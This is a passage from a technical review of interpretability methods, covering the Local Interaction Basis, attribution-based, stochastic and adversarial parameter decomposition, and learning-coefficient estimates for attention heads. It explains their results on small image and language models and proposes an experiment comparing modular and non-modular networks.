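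LIB also isolated a meaningful feature, the distinction between animals (six of the ten image classes) and vehicles (the other four). A single LIB coordinate in each layer was almost entirely responsible for telling them apart, while PCA spread the distinction over several coordinates. Ranking images by the final-layer coordinate put a random animal and a random vehicle in the correct order 93 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the full network. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced a coordinate's value with its average for the image's true category, accuracy on all ten classes rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. This replacement gives the network part of the answer, so the increase is evidence of what the coordinate represents but doesn't provide a better way to classify images.

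### Results on language models

In GPT2-small, the larger language model at 85 million parameters, one could remove 80 to 95 percent of the connections across attention and MLP layers in either the LIB or the PCA basis while raising the loss by less than 0.1. The LIB allowed slightly more removals in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the differences were noisy. In TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the LIB needed fewer connections than PCA in every attention and MLP layer.

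The coordinates were no easier to interpret than those of PCA. A token's position in the text explained about 97 percent of the variance of the first four coordinates in the middle of GPT2-small. Most of the others that Bushnaq and colleagues examined had no clear meaning. One was most active on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, but neither description fitted the texts on which it was moderately active. The connections also did not reveal modules.

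The amount of data may explain part of the difference between the two models. Bushnaq and colleagues used 10 million tokens to calculate the LIB's second rotation for TinyStories-1M, but only 512,000 for GPT2-small. However, they said that even raising the share of removable connections from about 80 to 90 percent would not have met their goals.

They suspected that the method failed because language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions. The experiments do not distinguish this explanation from others. For example, the basis averages over all inputs, so it may have missed structure that matters only on some of them. The next methods tried to address both problems.

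### From activations to weights

Sparse dictionary learning already allowed for more features than dimensions. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues thought its features were easier to interpret than the LIB's. But *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, by several of the same researchers, argues for decomposing the weights instead of the activations.

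One reason is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides the same activations into finer features. Suppose a layer applies one linear map. A dictionary method can still benefit from adding entries for more specific kinds of input, even though the layer does the same thing to all of them. Extra parts give no such benefit if the parts must add up to the layer's weights.

The paper also points out that sparse features can have dense connections between layers, so finding the features may not simplify the computation. Some computations are spread over several attention heads or layers, which makes them awkward to describe one activation vector at a time. A list of features also does not explain why related features, such as those for Einstein and for physics, point in similar directions.

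The alternative, parameter decomposition, is to write the network's parameters as a sum of vectors, called parameter components, θ₀ = P₁ + … + P_C. The components should be simple, and only a few should be necessary on any one input. This method uses the redundancy of directions that matter on only some inputs, while the Interaction Basis drops directions that never matter on the training data.

For example, suppose a network computes wx₁ + ux₂ and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing either weight changes the output on one of the inputs, so λ = 1 for the whole dataset. But only w affects the output on the first input and only u affects it on the second, so the natural components are (w, 0) and (0, u).

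Components can share weights. If the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the weights are (2, 3), the components are (2, −2) and (0, 5). Only the first affects the output on (1, 0), and only the second affects it on (1, 1), but both include the second weight.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), trains components that each have as many entries as the network has parameters. In each training step, it runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much every component contributed to the outputs. It then adds up the components with the highest estimates and runs the network again with only that sum as its weights. Training reduces three quantities:

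- the difference between the sum of all components and the original weights;
- the difference between the outputs of the two runs;
- a penalty on the singular values of the selected components, which encourages them to have low rank and span few layers.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* tests APD on networks where the researchers thought they knew the correct components. One network compresses five inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Few inputs are active at once, and when only the third is active, the network needs little more than the third column of W, because the ReLU suppresses interference with the other outputs. The five columns are therefore natural components. Singular value decomposition could not find them, because it splits W, which has rank 2, into at most two parts.

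APD recovered the columns' directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the components were only 89 percent as long as the columns. With 40 inputs and ten dimensions, the figures were 0.996 and 94 percent.

Another test network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). APD found a component for each function, even when half of the neurons were in a second layer. Some components also computed part of another function, and this error was more common in the two-layer network.

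APD was practical only for toy networks. Storing many components, each as large as the network, takes a lot of memory, and the results depended strongly on the number of components selected in each run, which a researcher would not normally know in advance. Gradient estimates can also be wrong, particularly when a function is saturated.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems with a method they call SPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices u_c v_cᵀ, called subcomponents, which take much less memory than full components. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions. SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a direct test of whether the network can do without a subcomponent. Each training step works as follows:

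1. Run the network on an input and record the activations a that enter each weight matrix.
2. For each subcomponent, feed the number v_c·a to a small auxiliary network, which predicts a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and multiply the subcomponent by g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c.
4. Add the scaled subcomponents together and run the network with the resulting weights.
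5. Adjust the subcomponents and the auxiliary networks to reduce the change in output, the causal importances, and the difference between the unscaled sum and the original weights.

A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can take any size from zero to its full value, regardless of the sizes of the others. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3, so both count as important.

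SPD thus doesn't account for the freedom to change one weight while adjusting another to compensate. The scalar chain wux with w = u = 1 has an effective parameter count of 1, but SPD would count both weights as important because neither can shrink on its own without changing the output. SPD's requirement is also stricter than local degeneracy in that an unimportant subcomponent must be completely removable, not just free to change slightly.

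SPD recovered the five columns in the first toy network with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and 99 percent of their length. In a harder version, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2×2 identity matrix between compression and reconstruction. APD failed on this network, but SPD found five subcomponents for the compression and two for the identity matrix, without splitting the identity into one piece per input.

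In the network that computes 100 functions, both methods found 100 components in the weights into the neurons. For the weights out of the neurons, APD also found about 100, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that were generally important together and so appeared to form a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues had not been sure which answer to expect, but they think SPD's is right and that APD's resulted from a poor choice for the number of selected components. SPD also worked on a version with three layers and 102 functions, although the results for the two- and three-layer networks depended on the random start.

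### Decomposing gradients

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) looks for sparsely used directions without reconstructing the weights. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) compare the network's output on each input with a baseline output and take the gradient of the difference. They can't use the behavioural loss for this because its gradient is zero at the reference network.

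L3D approximates each input's gradient as a combination of a few directions, which it learns by improving the approximation. If the gradient is exactly such a combination, moving the parameters perpendicular to all of those directions leaves that input's loss unchanged to first order. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), L3D selects the directions that contribute most to reconstructing the gradient and allows each one to have a rank above one.

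The directions L3D finds describe which weight changes affect which inputs. They do not have to add up to the original weights, so they do not divide those weights into parts. Chrisman and colleagues applied L3D to MobileNet-v3-small, an image classifier, and looked at the images most affected by ten of their favourite subnetworks. Because these were favourites, they can show that some subnetworks have a recognisable role, but not how common such subnetworks are.

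They also raised two objections that apply to other methods. Local gradients worked surprisingly well in their tests, but might fail for circuits whose effects are far from linear. A future training process might pack subnetworks so tightly that they interfere on most inputs, which would remove the degeneracy that L3D relies on. SPD partly addresses the first objection by directly testing the effect of removing subcomponents, but not the second, because it too needs most subcomponents to be unimportant on any given input.

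### Decomposing a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended SPD to a complete small language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses random scaling and also searches for the scaling of unimportant subcomponents that does the most damage.

Random tests may not be enough. Suppose 10,000 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by a small amount δ, half of them up and half down. If their scales are random, the errors mostly cancel, so the output typically changes by about 29δ. But an adversary can change the output by 5,000δ by removing only the subcomponents that push it down.

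VPD also penalises subcomponents that are important too often. Without this penalty, two unrelated computations could share a subcomponent. If uv₁ᵀ matters on 100 inputs and uv₂ᵀ on another 100, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ also has rank one and matters on all 200. The total importance is 200 either way, so penalising that total alone would not keep them separate. The extra penalty for a subcomponent that matters on n inputs is proportional to n log₂(1 + n), which grows slightly faster than n. Ignoring the constant factor, it is 1,530 if the two are merged and 1,332 if they are separate, so keeping them separate gives a lower penalty.

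The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are in the 24 matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. VPD used 9,972 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 are important at each position in a text. Those 205 contain between 1 and 3 percent as many numbers as the original matrices, depending on which matrices they come from. The full set of subcomponents contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, so VPD gives a much shorter description of what the network does on one input, but not of the whole network.

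The average loss on new text measures how well the decomposition reproduced the model. In the last column, a figure of 27 percent means the original model had reached that loss after 27 percent of its training.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full size | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
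| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

These results suggest that the important subcomponents account for much of the model's behaviour, but that the rest still contribute something. The decomposition did worse on the adversarial test, which searches for a damaging combination of subcomponents to remove. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Assigning equal probability to all of the model's 50,277 tokens gives a divergence of at most 10.8. The decomposition therefore doesn't meet the definition's requirement that the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as "clearly not at all robust" to this many steps, but say that complete robustness might not be desirable.

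Another comparison tested VPD against transcoders, which use sparse dictionaries to imitate a layer's computation. When all four MLP layers were replaced at once, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at a given level of sparsity. This test favoured VPD because it had been trained to reproduce the model's final outputs, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce the activations of individual layers. When the two methods were trained with matching objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, though it did better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

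The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' features. Those in attention layers often spanned several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues identified roles for some of these subcomponents, such as attending to the previous token. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words about emotions. These examples show what the method can do, but they don't measure how much of the model it explains.

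### Can the method scale?

Whether VPD works on larger models is in dispute. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) calls the four-layer model a toy and claims that VPD's results on larger models are uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing. It proposes grounding parameter decomposition in activations, which would partly reverse the move away from them.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) argues that decomposing the whole model is unnecessary. Its method searches only for components that the network uses on a chosen set of data, which greatly reduces the computation. However, finding components for one task does not show that the entire network has a useful decomposition.

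### What determines the components

The Interaction Basis is unique up to sign when its eigenvalues are distinct. Parameter decomposition has no comparable general guarantee. Its components must add up to the weights, and the preference for using few of them on each input rules out many alternatives. But if several subcomponents are always important together, only their sum is determined. In the toy network with an identity matrix, any two rank-one matrices that add up to the identity would do equally well.

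SPD's criteria do not depend on how a linear layer mixes its hidden units. Suppose the incoming weights are multiplied by an invertible matrix C, and the outgoing weights by C⁻¹ to cancel it. Applying the same changes to the subcomponents preserves their ranks and the effects of scaling them. APD's criteria can change under this transformation because its penalty on singular values can change.

Both methods are sensitive to how a computation is divided between layers. The previous section's network with output (w + u)tanh(x) requires one rank-one piece if the whole weight is in one layer, but two if the weight is divided between two layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* acknowledges this problem for APD and suggests that a version of the local learning coefficient might be a better measure of simplicity than rank.

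### Why components need not be independent

Components may not be independent in the sense of the additivity theorem even if the network uses them on different inputs. One example is a linear network that computes WᵀWx, where W has columns w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

On the first input, the output is (w₁·w₁, w₁·w₂) = (1, 0). Shrinking w₂, even to zero, doesn't change this output, so only w₁ is important. On the second input, only w₂ is important. The two columns are ideal components because they share no weights and are never both important on the same input.

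The behavioural loss, however, is

½(‖w₁‖² − 1)² + ½(‖w₂‖² − 1)² + (w₁·w₂)².

If w₂ is fixed, w₁ must keep its length and stay perpendicular to w₂, so its coefficient is 1. The same is true of w₂ when w₁ is fixed. But if both can vary, they can rotate together without changing the output. Only three independent changes to the four parameters affect the output, so the joint coefficient is 3/2 and the additivity gap is −1/2.

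If only the lengths of the columns vary, the last term stays at zero and the loss separates. SPD and VPD test only changes that shrink each component without changing its direction, so they cannot detect the rotation that makes these two components interact.

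## Measuring independence between parts of a trained network

Randomly changing the weights of two parts at the same time can reveal an interaction such as this rotation, which shrinking components without turning them cannot. The sampling method used to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) changes weights in this way, and researchers have applied it to the attention heads of language models. Most of their measurements concern one head at a time, so the independence of the heads remains largely untested.

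### What independence predicts

Lau and colleagues' LLC estimator draws random weights w near the trained weights w*, with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

A larger inverse temperature β makes high losses rarer, and a larger γ keeps the draws closer to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)),

where E is the average over the draws. The original version sets β to 1/log n, but Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, note that the sampler often behaves better at other values.

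For independent blocks w and u, this density is the product of a density over w and a density over u, so their estimates add exactly. This holds at any temperature, and even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. The estimates would not add if a hard limit on the total distance replaced the squared-distance term, because a large move in w would then reduce how far u could move.

Independence also implies that any function of w has zero covariance with any function of u. In the two-weight network with loss (wu − 1)², a decrease in one weight can offset an increase in the other near w = u = 1, so the weights are negatively correlated. Their correlation is about −2nβ/(2nβ + γ), which is −0.23 for nβ = 30 and γ = 200. However, a single zero covariance does not establish independence. For the loss w²u² at the origin, w and u are uncorrelated by symmetry, but w² and u² are negatively correlated.

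A more direct check needs no averages. If the loss separates, the mixed difference

L(w, u) − L(w, u*) − L(w*, u) + L(w*, u*)

is zero at every draw, so one clearly nonzero value is enough to rule out independence. It does not rule out additivity, because coefficients also add when a loss separates only up to constant factors. For w⁴ + w²u² + u⁴, the mixed difference at the origin is w²u², but the additivity gap is zero.

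### Estimating the additivity gap

Estimating the gap, which is the joint coefficient minus the sum of the separate ones, takes three sampler runs with the same settings. The sampler varies both blocks together in one run and each block alone in the other two. All other weights stay frozen in each run.

Sampling error limits how small a gap one can detect. When the low-loss volume behaves like ε^λ, the quantity nβ(L_n(w) − L_n(w*)) has a variance of about λ from draw to draw. With N independent draws per run, the standard error of the gap is therefore about

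√((λ + λ₁ + λ₂)/N).

For two blocks with coefficients of 50 each, 800 draws per run give a standard error of 0.5 in the estimated gap between the sum of their coefficients and their joint coefficient. A single output change that both blocks can make produces a gap of the same size. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 20,000 draws per run, and more in practice because successive draws are correlated.

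The localising term can hide a gap altogether. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature h (the second derivative of the loss) contributes

½ · h / (h + γ/nβ)

to the estimate, instead of the ½ it contributes to λ. Directions with curvature far below γ/nβ barely count. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, this threshold is 6.7. In the two-weight network at w = u = 1, each weight alone has curvature 2, and the pair has curvatures 4 and 0. The estimates are 0.115 for each weight and 0.188 for both, so the gap appears to be −0.04 when it is really −½. At nβ = 10,000, the estimated gap is −0.49. Obstruction is even harder to see. For w²u² at the origin, where the gap is +½, the estimate at nβ = 30 and γ = 200 is 0.0007.

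If all the curvatures are far below the threshold, the estimate is approximately nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, so it adds over blocks whether or not they interact, and the estimates would pass any test of additivity. In the two-weight network, for instance, the trace is 2 + 2 = 4.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) measures a posterior response in this regime for each of 128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers. In one experiment, the weights have a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.001 and the inverse temperature is 1,000, which puts the threshold at 1,000. The median ratio of the measured response to the trace formula's value, with the Fisher information matrix as the Hessian, was 1.004 on synthetic inputs and 1.007 on natural text. Such measurements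 can rank components by sensitivity but cannot show whether two of them interact. The ranking also depended on the scaling of the weights, although λ does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The rank correlation between results for raw weights and for a second scaling, labelled RMS, was 0.72 on synthetic inputs and 0.56 on natural text.

### Step size

Reducing γ or raising nβ lowers the threshold, but both make sampling slower. In Chen and Murfet's version of the sampler, each step estimates the gradient of nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² on a random batch, moves the weights by −η/2 times that estimate, and adds Gaussian noise of variance η. Exploring a flat direction takes about 2/(ηγ) steps. With η = 0.001, that is 10 steps if γ = 200 and 2,000 if γ = 1. Raising nβ requires a smaller η, because the sampler becomes unstable along a direction with curvature h when η(nβh + γ) reaches 4.

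Below that limit, a finite step size still makes the draws spread too widely. For a quadratic loss it multiplies the contribution of each direction by

1 / (1 − η(nβh + γ)/4).

This distorts the gap because the pair's largest curvature is at least as large as either block's. In the two-weight network with negligible γ, the estimated gap is −0.33 when ηnβ = 0.5 but +0.4 when ηnβ = 0.75, so too large a step size can make compensation look like obstruction.

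This error does not create a gap when the blocks are independent. If the loss separates on every batch, each block moves as it would alone, so the estimates still add even though they are biased. A gap clearly different from zero is therefore evidence of interaction at any step size, but one should repeat the runs with smaller steps before trusting its size or sign. Covariances between blocks, however, can be nonzero even if the losses separate, because both blocks receive their gradients from the same random batches, which can make them move together.

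### Coefficients of single attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the learning coefficient of one part of a network while holding all other weights fixed. This weight-refined LLC is the separate coefficient λ₁ in the additivity gap. They used an attention-only transformer with about three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, trained on next-token prediction on the Pile, a large text dataset. For each head, they ran four chains of 200 draws with nβ = 30, γ = 200 and η = 0.001, and repeated this at many points in training.

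Heads that did similar things had similar curves over training. Two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token. Two in the second layer, the induction heads, use the output of those heads to continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Most of the others memorise common groups of tokens, which Wang and colleagues call multigrams. Among the multigram heads of the second layer, those with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams. The grouping mostly carried over to three further training runs, although two of the four runs developed only one induction head.

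At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient when measured on the Pile, but one had a clearly higher coefficient when measured on computer code. Wang and colleagues then removed each head in turn and found that the one with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters.

Their evidence that heads depend on each other came mainly from other methods. For example, they disrupted the signals from the first layer's multigram heads to one bracket-matching head in the second layer, leaving other uses of those signals intact. At the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones. The refined coefficients had been a clue to where to look, because the first-layer heads' coefficients measured on simple multigrams fell at about the time these heads began to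 support the second layer.

The coefficients of the heads add up to the joint coefficient only if the additivity gap is zero, so they are not generally shares of a total for the network. In the earlier example of 100 tanh neurons, the separate coefficients added up to ten times the joint coefficient.

Wang and colleagues sampled the two induction heads together on code, as well as separately, which gave them the three estimates needed to measure a gap between the heads. But they used the joint curve to study when the heads developed and did not compare its height with the sum of the separate curves. A gap calculated from these estimates could also be inaccurate, because the researchers believe the ordering of the estimates is correct but cannot guarantee the values.

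Anyone using their settings for this purpose would also need to check them first. By the quadratic formulas above, a direction counts for half its full value at curvature 6.7, and the sampler becomes unstable at curvature 127. Wang and colleagues put the largest curvature at about 5,000 at its peak in training, though it was usually much smaller, so the step size may have distorted some of the estimates.

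### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used a covariance to study the same kind of transformer. Their susceptibility measures how a head's loss responds to a small shift in the data, for example towards legal text or towards one particular token in its context. Let φ be the rise in the overall loss when only the head's weights move, and ΔL the loss on the shifted data minus the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is

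χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on the new data even more, which suggests the head helps predict those data. Baker and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses the prediction.

They estimated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and applied principal component analysis to each layer separately. The first component explained 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and distinguished the ends of words from their beginnings. The second component explained only 1.8 and 0.4 percent of the variance, respectively, but it separated the induction heads, and the first-layer heads that feed them, from all the others. It did so in all four training runs.

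Part of the first component may come from the way they computed the covariance. They took the average of φΔL from runs in which only the head moves, but the average of ΔL from runs in which every weight moves. Writing E_C for an average of the first kind and E_all for one of the second, their estimate equals

−Cov_C(φ, ΔL) + E_C[φ] · (E_all[ΔL] − E_C[ΔL]).

The second term does not vanish when the shift in the data concerns only other parts of the network. It also depends on the token mostly through E_all[ΔL], which is the same for every head, so it gives all heads a common pattern even if they are independent. The sign of the observed common pattern is consistent with this explanation. It was positive for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, which are easy to predict, so their loss can rise further when all the weights move at random. Reporting the two terms separately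 would show how much of the pattern is due to the estimator.

Similar susceptibilities are not evidence of coupling, because two identical networks with separate inputs and outputs would respond to the same data in the same way even though their combined loss is a sum of separate terms. To test for coupling between two heads, one would vary the weights of both and compute the covariance between the loss with only the first head changed and the loss with only the second changed. If the heads are independent, this covariance is zero apart from the effect of shared batches.

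Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for all 384 heads of the language model Pythia-1.4B for about $5,000, or $13 a head. At the same price per run, testing all 73,536 pairs of heads would cost nearly a million dollars. It would be cheaper to start with known circuits.

Later work extends the method but still pairs a component with data instead of with another component. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) studies clusters of susceptibilities in language models, each computed for one component and one token in its context. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to connect data to structure inside a network, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies them outside language.

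### Rare patterns and weak links

An estimate made at a finite temperature can also miss interactions that matter only for rare patterns in the data. To study this, Chen and Murfet put the probability of each continuation given each context into a matrix and take its singular value decomposition. Each pair of singular vectors is a mode, which links a set of contexts to a set of continuations. In text from the Pile, for example, one mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to".

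The singular value reflects how common the pattern is. If a context x is always followed by the same token, and that token follows no other context, the singular value is the square root of the probability of x. A context with a probability of one in a million therefore has a singular value of 0.001. Chen and Murfet use the term "effective distribution" for the result of removing the modes whose singular values are below some cutoff and adjusting what remains so that it is still a probability distribution.

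They prove that the LLC estimate is nearly the same for the true and effective distributions if two conditions hold wherever the sampler goes:

1. The gradients of the two losses differ by less than a small constant A.
2. The two losses differ by less than a small constant B.

The first condition keeps the sampler on nearly the same path. Along a given path, the second condition limits the difference between the estimates to 2nβB, because λ̂ is nβ times a difference between two losses. If B = 0.001, the limit is 0.06 at nβ = 30 and 20 at nβ = 10,000. A higher inverse temperature can therefore reveal finer patterns.

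It is uncertain how well real transformers meet these conditions. Chen and Murfet argue that a network has little gradient towards patterns it lacks the capacity to learn. For the second condition, they give a plausibility argument that treats every removed mode as a context with a unique continuation. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and text that carries one bit of information per token, the argument works for contexts longer than 33 tokens, which is short for a modern language model.

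The result concerns patterns in the data, but it also limits what one can learn about weak links between modules. Suppose a link matters for only one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens has curvature 1,000 in the link's weight. The curvature of the average loss is then 0.1. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the link adds 0.007 to the estimate instead of ½, and nβ would have to reach 2,000 for the link to add ¼. Bushnaq and colleagues' logarithmic rule similarly leaves out links below a threshold that depends on the loss cutoff. An estimated gap of zero therefore means only that the modules have no interaction strong enough to detect at that temperature.

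Choosing different data can help more than changing the temperature. If every token in the dataset used the link, the curvature would be 1,000 and the link would add 0.497 at the original settings. Wang and colleagues used a similar approach when they compared the two induction heads on code.

### Comparing modular and non-modular networks

A limited search found no experiment that compares the learning coefficients of more and less modular networks on the same task. Such an experiment would test Bushnaq and colleagues' central claim more directly than any measurement above.

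The network would need spare hidden units, because the task alone determines whether a tanh network without redundant units is modular. One could proceed as follows:

1. Train many copies of a dense network on a task that consists of two separate functions. In half of the copies, penalise the weights that link the two modules. In the other half, penalise equally many weights chosen at random.
2. Remove the penalties and continue training until both groups reach the same loss.
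3. Check how strongly the modules in each copy are linked, since some unpenalised links may have grown back or disappeared.
4. Estimate the coefficient of the whole network with every weight free to move, including the links, at several temperatures and step sizes.
5. Estimate the additivity gap between the modules, first with the links frozen and then with the links included in one of the blocks.

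The random penalties in the first step control for the effect of small weights in general. Lower coefficients in the more modular copies at equal loss would support the claim that modularity increases degeneracy. The gaps would help show whether the difference came from less obstruction between modules, as Bushnaq and colleagues propose. Testing whether ordinary training is more likely to reach the modular solutions would require copies trained without any penalty.

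The measurements would first need to be calibrated on networks whose λ is known exactly. In the earlier network with three tanh units, for example, λ is 0.25 lower in the modular arrangement. Measuring this difference with a standard error of 0.05 would require about 4,000 independent draws for each arrangement, at a temperature low enough for the estimates to approach the exact values.

*Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017) describes an experiment that could be used to calibrate the gap on larger networks. It trained a single network on data generated by three separate networks, then used a method unrelated to learning coefficients to divide the trained network into three independent parts. It then made the task less modular by adding one to ten bundles of connections among the networks that generated the data. Repeating the experiment with learning coefficients estimated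 by sampling would show whether the estimated gap moves away from zero as the parts become more dependent. This test could not replace the comparison at equal loss, because each added bundle also changes the task.
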